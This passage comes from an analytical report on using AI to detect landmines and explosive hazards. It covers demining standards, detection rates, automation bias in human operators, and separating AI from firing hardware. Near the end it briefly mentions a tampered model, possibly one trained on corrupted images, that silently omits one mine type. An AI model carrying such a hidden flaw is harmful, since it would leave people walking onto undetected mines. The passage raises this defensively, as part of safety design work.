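The calculation also assumes that the targets are independent and resemble those the system will encounter in use. Seven hundred and fifty photographs of one mine do not count as 750 targets, and tests on short grass provide little evidence of how well the system finds mines in long grass. A buyer who wanted the same assurance for each of four mine types on each of three kinds of ground would need to test 9,000 targets.

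Mine clearance faced this problem before AI. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, pointed out that inspecting a field after clearance is a weak check because so few mines are left to find, and an inspector who uses the same method as the clearance team may miss the same mines. Trevelyan proposed scattering known targets before or during the work, without telling the deminers where or how many. He estimated that a team that found all of 200 such targets would have covered 99% of the area, with 90% confidence (the formula above gives about 87%). The same method would suit an AI survey, as long as the people who set the threshold did not know where the targets were.

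### Where the 99.6% figure comes from

The 99.6% standard that people often expect AI for demining to meet dates from the first generation of international standards. According to IMAS's *Glossary of mine action terms definitions and abbreviations* (2019), working groups at a conference in Denmark proposed such standards in July 1996, and a UN-led group developed them later that year. By 2000, Trevelyan was describing 99.6% as the standard that the UN and its agencies had adopted and were already redrafting. It is unclear why they chose 99.6% rather than 99% or 99.9%, and Trevelyan also saw "little intellectual foundation" for a replacement.

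Critics also objected to the figure on safety grounds. The Norwegian paper argued that it was too low, because in realistic conditions mines could remain the leading cause of death on land that had met the standard. A percentage also doesn't show how many mines remain unless the original number is known. Clearing 99.6% of 1,000 mines leaves four in the ground, while clearing the same share of ten will usually leave none. Trevelyan preferred to count the devices left per square metre, and estimated that an acceptable level for Afghanistan was between one per hectare and one per ten hectares.

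Today's standards do not include such a percentage in their definition of cleared land. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, quotes the current wording in the Winter 2026 issue of *Counter-IED Report*. It requires the removal or destruction of "all specified EO hazards to a specified depth", where EO means explosive ordnance. Land therefore fails the standard if any specified mine remains above that depth, but the definition does not cover a bomb below it. Even a proven detection rate of 99.6% would not meet the current standard for clearance.

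### Can AI help with survey if it cannot clear land?

The best-known case against relying on AI to find mines is *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* (2024) by Russell Gasser, a consultant who has worked on mine-action technology since the 1990s. Gasser accepted that a drone with AI could find a few types of visible surface mine more than 95% of the time, but wrote that getting from there to near-perfect detection of buried, unknown and improvised devices on all kinds of ground would be "a monumental task".

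The 2026 results support this, and suggest that 95% was too high for ground that looks different from the training images. Past experience also supported Gasser's view. By 1998, research on new ways to clear mines had cost nearly $1 billion, and enthusiasts had promoted airborne sensors and thermal imaging for more than twenty years, but deminers had adopted almost none of these methods.

Gasser also objected to how developers test and sell these systems. One or two trials in carefully prepared conditions are too few, and most developers keep their training data secret. If the system misses a mine, there is no audit trail to explain the error or show how to prevent another, and it is unclear who is liable. Gasser wanted standard training data, agreed criteria for success and trials overseen by independent experts in both demining and AI.

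Some of these objections are easier to meet than others. The SULAND, *AMLID* and Oklahoma data are all public, so outsiders can compare models on the same images. If a survey team keeps every photograph and score, investigators can check whether a missed mine was visible and how close its score came to the detection threshold, though they may still not learn why the model gave it a low score. Gasser's warning about hallucination is weaker, because the 3–16% error rates the article cites come from language models, which write text, not from detectors trained on labelled images.

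Gasser does recommend AI for translation, planning, reports, staff training and teaching people about the danger of mines, but warns that a failure in detection could discredit these uses too.

Many researchers who work on AI detection agree that it cannot clear land. Lekhak and colleagues write that their results do not support using detection alone to declare an area safe. They want it to help survey teams decide where to look first. Karwandyar calls the Binghamton method "a first-pass analysis" of whether a place might be hazardous. UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025) describes a two-day event in Ukraine where about 50 people used some 30,000 images from real demining operations to train detection models. UNDP plans more testing before anyone uses the software in the field, and has given no accuracy figures.

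A detector that is much too weak for clearance can still be very good at spotting a scattered minefield, because a survey needs to find only one mine to establish that a field is mined. Suppose a detector finds 67.5% of visible mines, as the best model did on the American images, and five mines lie in the open. If its misses are unrelated, the chance that it overlooks all five is about 0.4%. If there is only one visible mine, though, the chance of overlooking it is 32.5%, and if all five are buried, the camera will probably miss every one.

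The harm from a missed mine depends on what people do with an empty survey result. If the land stays under suspicion until a team has searched it, the miss may delay the search but does not send anyone onto the mine. If the survey removes the land from the list of suspected areas, the miss is as dangerous as one during clearance. Keeley argues that practitioners must deliver land with the same remaining risk whichever method they use. On that view, a survey that releases land must meet the same standard as clearance.

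Keeley adds that partial clearance can make people less safe. Mines in a field that everyone avoids hurt nobody, but removing 80% of them may persuade farmers to go back in.

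## What does an operator need in order to be in control, and does it work?

To control a mine-finding system, an operator needs to see the evidence behind each suggestion, have time to judge it, and be able to reject it. Trained operators reject most of a machine's false alarms. But rejecting false alarms doesn't help them find mines the software failed to mark, and people who rely on its marks may search the rest of the image less well. In the two experiments closest to this work, both on sonar images of the seabed, people were no better at finding mines with a machine's help than without it.

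### Conditions that a tester can check

An operator who sees only a red dot labelled "anti-tank mine" and has ten seconds to press a button is still in the loop. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, reports that some participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons call this "nominal human control". The operator is there mainly to satisfy a policy, and may be blamed for a result they had no real power to change.

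Boardman and McNeish work at Dstl, but their paper is research, not ministry policy. They start from six things, all matters of degree, that a NATO team thought a person needs to be in control: a free choice between the possible actions, the means to change what the system does, time to use those means, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict how it will behave.

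Boardman and McNeish turn these six needs into draft engineering requirements. One draft requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand what is happening, decide and act. Each project would replace bracketed words like these with a measurable criterion and write a test for it, probably with real users in a live or simulated setting. The Ministry of Defence has not published any such criteria for GARA.

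For a system that looks for explosive hazards, control comes down to eight conditions, and a tester could check all of them:

| What the operator needs | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The original image as well as the label | Show operators some wrong labels and count how many they notice |
| A stated confidence that matches reality | Take the objects scored around 0.8 on similar ground and see how many are munitions |
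| Enough time | Measure how long a sound judgement takes and compare it with the time the task allows |
| Authority to refuse | Read the orders, and ask operators what happens to someone who refuses |
| A way to disagree or ask for another look | Compare the effort needed to reject a mark with the effort needed to accept it |
| A way to abort | Time the abort, including when the radio link is poor |
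| Training in how the AI fails | Ask operators to predict which objects the software will miss |
| A record of who decided what | Pick a past task and try to reconstruct each decision |

Operators need to see the original image because the label and the score both come from it. An operator who sees only the label has nothing to check it against. Radar and magnetometer traces take more skill to read than photographs.

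An operator's authority to refuse depends more on the unit than on the software. If a commander has promised to open a road by noon, the technician may feel unable to press the reject button.

Operators' training also goes out of date. A retrained model may fail on different objects, so operators would have to learn its weaknesses again. Boardman and McNeish call for continued feedback from users for the same reason, particularly after retraining or a move to a new environment.

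### One mine, from first image to detonation

Suppose a convoy needs a farm track, and a drone photographs a dark, round object on the verge. The software labels it an anti-tank mine and gives it a score of 0.71. The ministry has not published GARA's procedure, but under ordinary EOD practice and a strict reading of Pollard's conditions, people would decide at eight points:

1. A commander chooses the track to survey, and someone sets the score above which the software marks an object. With a threshold of 0.75, this object would never appear on the map.
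2. The operator compares the mark with the original image and accepts or rejects it.
3. If the image is unclear, the operator decides whether to ask for another look, from a lower height or with a different sensor. A person then sends the drone.
4. The commander decides how urgent the object is, and whether to wait for an EOD team or send the convoy another way.
5. An EOD technician decides what the object is and what condition it is in, probably using closer images from a robot. The software's label is only one piece of evidence.
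6. The EOD team leader recommends what to do, and the incident commander weighs the effect on the mission. Suppose they agree to destroy the mine where it lies.
7. The team leader confirms that everyone has left the danger area and decides to fire. If a vehicle appears on the track before then, the team leader aborts.
8. The team leader checks whether the charge has neutralised the mine, and the commander decides whether to reopen the track.

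A useful record would give, for each point, the person's name, the time and the image they saw. For the first point, it would also give the threshold, because whoever set it decided in advance which objects nobody would look at.

Pollard's promise about identification and neutralisation clearly covers points 5 to 7, and arguably point 2.

### Why approval does not catch a miss

Approval before firing protects against false alarms and wrong identifications. If the object by the road is a tractor part, the technician has several chances to notice. If the software has mislabelled a munition, the technician can change the safe distance and the method. Approval does not protect against missed munitions, because the technician is only asked to approve objects the software has flagged.

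Suppose a road network contains 1,000 mines and the software misses 5% of them, or 50. If operators check only the places the software marks, all 50 stay in the ground. If another person searches every image independently and misses 20% of those 50, ten mines remain, or 1% of the total. But if that person has come to rely on the software and only glances at the unmarked ground, they might miss 80% of the 50, leaving 40 mines, or 4% of the total, even though the software is just as accurate.

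Better software can leave more mines behind if it makes searchers less alert. A detector that misses 10% of mines, used with an alert searcher who misses 20% of those, leaves 2% of the mines. A detector that misses 5% leaves all of that 5% if the searcher relies on it completely. Searchers may rely more on a more accurate detector. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what it did not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

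The 5% miss rate is also optimistic. The best model in the SULAND test missed 32.5% of the mines on unfamiliar ground. At that rate, the alert searcher would leave 6.5% of the mines undetected and the reliant searcher 26%. Both calculations assume that a person can see the mines that the software missed, but thick grass may hide a mine from both the person and the software.

An independent search takes a lot of time, so people will be tempted to skip it. The survey in the previous section produced 100,000 image tiles and about 110 marks. Checking the marks at three minutes each takes five and a half hours, while looking at every tile for three seconds takes 83 hours.

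Breast screening gives an idea of what is missed when nobody checks the images that software has cleared. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, published in February 2026, compares AI's decisions with those that radiologists had already made. At one setting, the AI ruled out scans from 223 women who had cancer, 141 of whom the radiologists had caught. It also kept for review 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed. Even if radiologists then found half of those 66, screening would miss 108 more cancers than before.

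### Do machine marks help people find mines?

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel on a job they had trained for, searching sonar scans of the seabed for targets. The researchers had inserted images of targets into the scans. In some sessions a machine drew dashed circles round suspected targets. The operator clicked "accept" or "reject", drew a box round the object, chose its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The machine made false alarms and missed some targets, at rates similar to those of equipment in service. The researchers kept these rates secret.

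When rested, the operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the machine and 78.7% without it, a difference of about one target in 180. Each scan held five main targets. The false alarm rates were similar. The search took an average of 103 minutes with the machine and 89 without, but the evidence for a real difference in time was weak.

These operators were fairly sceptical. They rejected about 73% of the software's wrong marks, but also about 22% of its correct ones, which is a serious problem in mine clearance. In the example with 1,000 mines, the software correctly marks 950. Operators who rejected 22% of those would reject more than 200 real mines, about four times as many as the software missed. So one operator's rejection shouldn't be enough to remove an object from the map. A second person could check it first.

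Smith and colleagues kept participants awake for about 24 hours and tested them repeatedly. The participants' detection rate with the machine held steady, but their average confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. In real operations, these confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise a threat. Smith and colleagues did not run a night session without the machine, so they could not tell whether it had helped tired operators. An earlier study of theirs suggests that tired operators do just as well without it.

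Novices did no better with a machine's help. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university community to look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The machine alone was right on 83% of the images. After some practice, the participants were right on 84% without it and on 81% or 82% with it, depending on whether the researchers had set it to give fewer or more false alarms.

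A person and a machine of that quality should be able to do better together. Signal detection theory gives a ceiling of about 92% if their errors are unrelated and their judgements are weighted by confidence. But the machine in this experiment only drew a rectangle, without showing how strong its evidence was, so the participants could not tell when to defer to it. Smith and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value with each mark for a similar reason, though they did not test this.

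Neither experiment separates the targets that the machine marked from the ones it missed. The most useful study for that comes from medicine. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 professional film readers 60 sets of breast X-rays, 30 of which showed cancer. A program had marked suspicious areas, but the researchers had chosen the cases so that it failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly. The readers knew the program from an earlier trial, where it had missed less than a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now do worse.

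The readers using the program found only 52% of the cancers. To see whether the cases were simply hard, Alberdi and colleagues showed the same X-rays without marks to 19 other readers with similar experience. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the program had failed to mark. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers.

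The readers with the program were told to look at the films as usual before looking at its marks, and they still did worse. They were also in a similar position to a soldier whose drone software worked well on the training area but misses more mines on foreign ground, with nothing on the screen to show that it has got worse.

One explanation is attention. In the experiments of *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University, useful visual cues drew people's attention and made them worse at searching for targets without a cue. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts, from older research on over-trust, that people will not question what an AI leaves out without saying so. No published experiment appears to measure how many unmarked mines EOD operators miss with and without a modern detector, so the 80% in the example above is only an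 illustration.

### How often do people accept a wrong answer?

Researchers have studied wrong advice much more than missing advice. The results vary so widely that a single figure for automation bias would be misleading.

Kahn and colleagues provide the best recent military evidence. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave the cadets advice, which they said came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier.

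On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be alarming in a minefield. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it. Judging by the number of trials, the 45% appears to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

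Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description gave no information about its accuracy, though they see the cadets' response as sensible trust. Officers who respond to assurances about testing will also respond to an assurance that is wrong, for instance one based on trials on easier ground.

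Doctors have shown much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

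Experience protected readers more fully from the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small 2025 study in which nine people read brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times.

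In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led medical experts to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. A test of whether operators have enough time should therefore measure how serious their mistakes are as well as how many they make.

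Some of the variation depends on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. This is encouraging for EOD technicians, who know the task and have good reason to care about the answer, but less so for the ordinary soldiers Dstl also hopes to equip. However, wrong suggestions badly misled the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who were also experts doing a familiar task.

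### The "sticking plaster" criticism

*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), uses this kind of weakness to argue that defence relies too much on the human in the loop. Stuart Nelson, who wrote it and works at the innovation company Plexal, calls the human in the loop a "temporary and necessary" safeguard, but says it will not be enough as AI systems become more complex and act faster than people can respond. He adds that an enemy may feed a system false data, and that human oversight alone won't catch this if the operator can't see it.

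Nelson adds that another AI often writes the explanations operators receive, and these can hide the original system's faults. He wants defence to test systems under real conditions, build them to withstand failure, and treat human oversight as one of several checks.

Nelson is right about mines that the detector misses. Requiring human approval won't reveal them, so someone has to improve the detector, search the ground again or tell the commander how much risk remains. His argument about speed is weaker for mine clearance. LASR accepts that human oversight works well in slower, low-risk settings, and deliberate clearance is usually slow, though it is hardly low-risk.

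Nelson also hopes for systems that refer decisions to people only when it matters. In mine detection, the software would have to use its own score to pick out the doubtful cases. It misses a mine when it scores that mine too low, so it would often fail to refer the missed mines to a person.

The case for requiring a person to approve each detonation is that a detonation cannot be undone and false alarms are common. A machine that detonated everything it marked as a hazard would act on every false alarm. The sonar operators in Smith's experiment made mistakes, but they rejected nearly three-quarters of the false alarms. A team leader can also take account of things outside the sensor's view, such as a farmer walking towards the cordon.

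People may find it easier to overrule a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study from January 2026, second readers of breast scans who were given a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms.

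Both positions are compatible with GARA's requirement. Requiring a person's approval protects well against firing on the wrong object but poorly against missing a mine, so the ministry would be mistaken to count it as protection against both.

### Disagreement and traceability

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel, made up largely of outside academics and people from industry, raised similar concerns on 3 December 2025 when it discussed how to update the policy on responsible AI. According to the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members warned that AI might leave people fewer opportunities to influence a system's output. They asked for an emphasis on "ways for the human to disagree with the machine".

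Dr Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke about AI that supports decisions on military targets. Blanchard argued that a wrong output causes harm only if a person believes and acts on it, so the ministry should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it.

This works well for a false alarm. A miss is harder to challenge because it appears as a blank patch on the map, and a driver following the map may not realise that there is anything to challenge. Operators must therefore also be able to add an object that the software did not mark and report that a cleared area looks suspicious.

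Panel members also called traceability a key concept and suggested that future doctrine could look at how units track the many smaller actions informed by AI, and how people check them. They warned that AI used in the steps before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. In EOD, the equivalent influences are the alert threshold, the ranking of suspect points and the choice of images to show the technician, all of which would be missing from a record of only the final order to fire.

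The panel only advises. The actions that the UK Ministry of Defence lists as agreed at the end of the meeting concern future meetings and further comments. None commits the ministry to a disagreement function or a new kind of record, for GARA or any other project.

### Which remedies have evidence?

The most promising remedy is to have the person and the software search separately, then compare their results. The January 2026 breast screening study summarises a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan, while the other still read every scan. Together, the radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but the number of disagreements that needed a further decision rose by 38%. In mine clearance, each disagreement would mean another drone pass or a visit by a technician.

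Telling operators to look for themselves first is probably not enough, since Alberdi's readers had that instruction. The software could instead hide its marks until the operator has finished searching an area and saved the result. This would lose most of the time the AI was meant to save, so a commander might reserve this method for routes that many people will use, or for a random sample of the rest.

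*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes another method, used at airports, in which scanners project stored pictures of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Real threats are so rare that screeners get out of the habit of reporting them. The projected images make targets more common, give screeners regular feedback and let managers measure screeners' performance. The paper treats better detection as likely but not proven.

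A drone survey could do the same with pictures of mines, much as Trevelyan proposed for targets in the ground. The software should leave some of the inserted pictures unmarked. The share of those that operators find would measure how well they search ground that the software has passed as clear, and would replace the guess of 20% or 80% with a measured figure. The system would have to remove the inserted pictures before anyone used the map.

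The way a screen presents images can also help. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (August 2025) reports that people search more accurately when they see an image one segment at a time, and names the search for sea mines as a possible use. Showing the segments in turn makes it harder to skip one, and the paper cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammograms lie in areas that the radiologist never searched.

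Operators should also be able to disagree with the AI easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when this took extra effort. If an operator can accept a mark with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the design encourages acceptance. For explosives, there is a case for making accepting and rejecting equally slow, since a hasty rejection can leave a mine in the ground.

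Warnings are easy to give but have only a weak effect. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, from April 2026, people sorted simple images with the help of a system that gave wrong advice on one kind of image. People who were warned got 32% of the misleading cases wrong, compared with 35% for people who were not warned and 4% for people without any AI. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rates were 15% with it and 24% without. Knocton and colleagues likewise found that telling people the machine's false alarm rate made them trust it more and respond more consistently, but did not help them tell mines from other objects.

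Explanations that an operator can check against the image may help more. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (May 2026), people read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, those with a checkable explanation switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for those without one. This is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that they made better decisions. Explanations also can't help an operator find a mine that the software missed, because there is no mark to explain.

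The record of decisions could also give early warning that operators have stopped searching the images themselves. If a unit's operators accept every mark for a month and never add an object of their own, either the software has made no mistakes or they are no longer looking for them. A supervisor can find out which by having someone search a sample of the same images without the marks.

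## How can AI be kept separate from the vehicle and the disposal munition?

Requiring a person to decide when to fire achieves little if a software fault can set off the charge anyway. Separating the AI from platform control and disposal munitions, as Pollard said GARA does, prevents this. In the strongest version, the firing hardware has no connection to the AI, so nothing the AI computes can fire the munition. An inspector can confirm this by examining the equipment. But a wrong label or position can still mislead a person, and separation doesn't reveal a mine that the software missed.

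### Who may give the machine a command

A separated system has two paths. On the first, a camera or radar sends data to the AI, which produces a label, a score and a position for an operator to look at. The second carries commands to the motors or the firing hardware, and the AI cannot send commands along it.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an uncrewed vehicle check who sent each command and whether the command makes sense in the vehicle's current state. The vehicle should reject any command that fails either check, report it and fall back on a preset response, such as doing nothing.

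Some valid commands come from software. A drone's autopilot, for example, adjusts the motors many times a second, far faster than a person could. Separation allows this as long as engineers have tested the autopilot separately and the recognition software cannot send it commands.

The guide is stricter about explosives. It states that ordnance and the systems that release or fire it "cannot be controlled by AI functionality". Firing should require at least two separate messages in the right order, each the result of a separate deliberate action, and the vehicle should not be able to produce both by itself. This way, a slip of the hand or one stray signal cannot fire the ordnance.

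The two-message rule is older than the current concern about AI. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) includes the rule and lists EOD and minefield breaching among the uses of uncrewed systems. A review of more than 115 policy documents for the guide found no existing US policy that covered the rule.

Both documents are guidance, so an American programme can depart from them if it records its reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk. The 2021 guide also allows some automatic firing, because a "control entity", which can be a person or software, can consent to firing under criteria that an operator has set or checked in advance. Conventional software is apparently allowed to control the munition, although AI is not. Read strictly, GARA's requirement for a human in the loop would prohibit this.

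### Three degrees of separation

The weakest form of separation is to run the AI and the control software as separate programs on one computer. The operating system gives each program its own memory and a share of the processor's time, and the control program accepts only certain kinds of message. If the AI program crashes or produces nonsense, the vehicle should carry on normally. But both programs depend on the same processor, power supply and operating system, so a fault in any of these can affect both. An attacker who takes over the operating system also controls both programs.

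Engineers have to test the boundary between the programs under stress to show that this arrangement is safe. They could flood the AI program with images, crash it on purpose and corrupt its output, while checking that the control program still responds on time. They would need to repeat at least some of these tests after updating the operating system or installing a model that uses more memory.

A stronger arrangement uses two computers joined by a one-way data link, which carries sensor data from the vehicle to the AI computer and nothing back. The link can be optical, with only a transmitter at the vehicle's end and only a receiver at the AI computer's end. A crash, an overload or malicious software on the AI computer then can't affect the vehicle through that link. A one-way link in the opposite direction would let the AI send the vehicle the commands that the design is meant to block.

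The evidence for this arrangement is a complete list of connections, plus tests showing that no data flows back. Inspectors have to look for less obvious routes, such as a maintenance socket, a shared memory card or a second radio. The operator's tablet is a likely weak point. If the same tablet shows the AI's marks and steers the drone, a software fault could send a mark to the drone as a destination.

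Dstl's account of the November 2025 trial is consistent with AI that only reports what it finds. Dstl has not said which computer ran the AI or whether the operators flew the drones from that same computer.

In the strongest arrangement, the firing hardware has no connection to the AI. The EOD team leader fires from a separate control unit over a separate link, so a wrong label, software crash or hacked model can't fire the charge directly. Inspection alone can confirm that there is no connection. The firing hardware can still develop faults, so it needs its own safety tests, as it would on a robot without AI. Retraining the AI doesn't change the firing system, so those test results remain valid.

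This protects only against unwanted firing. If a self-driving vehicle carries the munition, the driving software still determines where the munition goes. A project could separate some functions more strictly than others, for example with a one-way link for the survey drone and unconnected hardware for the charge.

### A checker for movement

If the AI is completely separate from the vehicle, an operator has to order every closer look. The US guide describes a compromise called a "deterministic checkpoint", in which a person or a simple, predictable program reviews what the AI proposes before the vehicle carries it out. For example, if the AI proposes taking a photograph from a lower height, the program checks whether the new position is inside the search area, above a minimum height and clear of other drones. If any check fails, the drone stays where it is. Engineers can test these few rules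 thoroughly without understanding how the AI reached its proposal.

This works for flying because a short program can check whether a position is safe. No similar rule exists for checking whether a photograph shows a mine, so this kind of checker would not make it safe to let the AI fire.

### Less authority, less proof

Engineers can often estimate how frequently a switch or motor will fail from records of similar parts. They can't do this for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. The American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, therefore instead uses the severity of the possible accident and the degree of control the software has over the hardware, according to LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools.

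The standard has five software control categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact. The redundant fault tolerant category includes software that issues a command which a person or another controller has to complete, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association. The system must also have independent protection against each hazard.

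NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) has a similar scheme. It combines the software's category with the severity of the accident to give an index from 1, which calls for the most safety work, to 5, which calls for ordinary software development. These are the indexes for the most severe class of accident, with examples from EOD:

| NATO category | What the software might do | Index |
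|---|---|---|
| I | Fire a charge with no possibility of intervention | 1 |
| IIa | Start a firing sequence that an independent safety system has time to stop | 1 |
| IIb | Show a danger that the operator must act on immediately | 1 |
| IIIa | Prepare a command that a person must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
| IIIb | Supply information for safety decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
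| IV | Perform a task unrelated to safety | 3 |

At index 1, NATO recommends an independent code review and a safety analysis of all the code. At index 2, it no longer recommends the independent review, and engineers analyse only the parts they have prioritised, but they still rerun every integration test after a change. At index 3, they no longer have to rerun every integration test, and at index 4, the code needs no special safety work.

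When an accident could kill, taking away the AI's power to fire lowers its index by only one step. The greater benefit is that engineers can completely examine the part that controls the charge, because it can be a short conventional program or plain hardware.

The lower index also depends on several independent safeguards. GARA probably has them against a wrong detonation, but may have none against a missed mine. For a driver who relies on the map, the software fits category IIb better, because NATO's description of that category covers failures that allow an accident or do not prevent one. The index is then 1, the same as for software that fires by itself. So a developer who considered only accidental firing would test the detector too lightly.

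### What counts as proof for a trained model?

Much of the work in NATO's scheme is reading and analysing code. This reveals little about a trained image model, whose behaviour depends mainly on millions of numbers learned from examples. According to a 2023 presentation at NDIA, MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. A catalogue of standards lists the September 2023 edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current.

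The US guide says using AI does not reduce how much checking a system needs. It also says a machine should not use newly learned behaviour that affects safety until someone has validated it. Under the American rule, a model retrained by Dstl would have to be tested before anyone relied on it, however quick the retraining.

One cautious approach is to assume that the software always fails. Another NDIA presentation describes this as typical in fault tree analysis, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of separate failures. Suppose a team destroys the wrong object only if the AI mislabels it, the technician accepts the label and the team leader misses the mistake. If the chances of these failures are 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, the chance of destroying the wrong object is 1 in 20,000. If the AI is always wrong, that chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A project that can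 accept 1 in 1,000 doesn't need to prove anything about the AI's labels.

This multiplication assumes that the people judge the object independently of the AI. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so the real risk could be higher than 1 in 1,000.

Under the same assumption, the detection software misses every mine, so a commander has to treat the surveyed road as unsearched. To get any safety benefit from the map, the project needs evidence of the detection rate, which no form of separation can provide.

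Britain's Ministry of Defence document *DSA 03.OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), which covers ordnance safety, refers to Def Stan 00-56 for safety management. That standard relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Giving the AI less authority makes the argument shorter. If the AI is not connected to the firing hardware, a wiring diagram and an inspection can support the claim that it cannot fire the charge. If the AI and the firing software run on one computer, the same claim needs evidence about the processor, the operating system and every message between the programs.

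### Which faults does separation contain?

The table assumes a well-separated system, in which the AI runs on its own computer, receives data through a one-way link, and has no connection to the firing hardware.

| Fault | Does separation contain it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Partly: the machine cannot fire because of the label | A person chooses the wrong safe distance or method |
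| Frozen display | No | The team leader fires after looking at an old picture of an empty danger area |
| Lost link | Partly: losing the AI's data does not cut the command link | If the command link fails, the vehicle may do something nobody intended |
| Wrong coordinates | Partly: the vehicle cannot drive there on the AI's order | An operator sends a robot or convoy to the wrong place |
| Tampered model | Partly: the model cannot send commands | The model leaves one type of mine off the map |

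A frozen display is dangerous because it can look normal. A visible clock on each image would help the operator notice, and the firing unit could block firing if the latest image were more than a few seconds old. The US guide recommends an independent display of safety information, including the vehicle's location, who controls it and the state of its weapon.

Designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do if it loses its link to the operator. The guide recommends that it switch to a safe state after a set time without contact, and that the operator get an immediate warning. The right safe state depends on what the vehicle is carrying. A survey drone can usually fly home, but a robot with a live charge should not drive back to its team.

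Commands can also arrive late. The guide gives the example of a drone that receives an order to fire just before it loses contact. By the time the link returns, someone may have walked into the danger area. The guide therefore suggests limiting how long an undelivered message remains valid and setting an expiry time for approvals to engage a target.

A tampered model may work perfectly on every type of munition except one, so operators would have little reason to suspect it. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires appropriate protection against tampering and cyberattack. A basic precaution is to check that the installed file is identical to the one the testers approved, but this will not help if an attacker corrupted the training images before the tests. Testers could still find the gap by showing the system examples of every mine type it might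 encounter, as long as they know which types those are.

### When bad data reaches a person

NATO describes an accident in which a device that could not fire anything caused a deadly strike. A company of coalition troops used a GPS device to send the position of an enemy convoy to an attack aircraft, which passed it to a guided weapon. The device briefly lost power. When it came back on, it sent its own position, and the weapon hit the company. The device was designed as a locator beacon for search and rescue, where sending its own position would have been correct.

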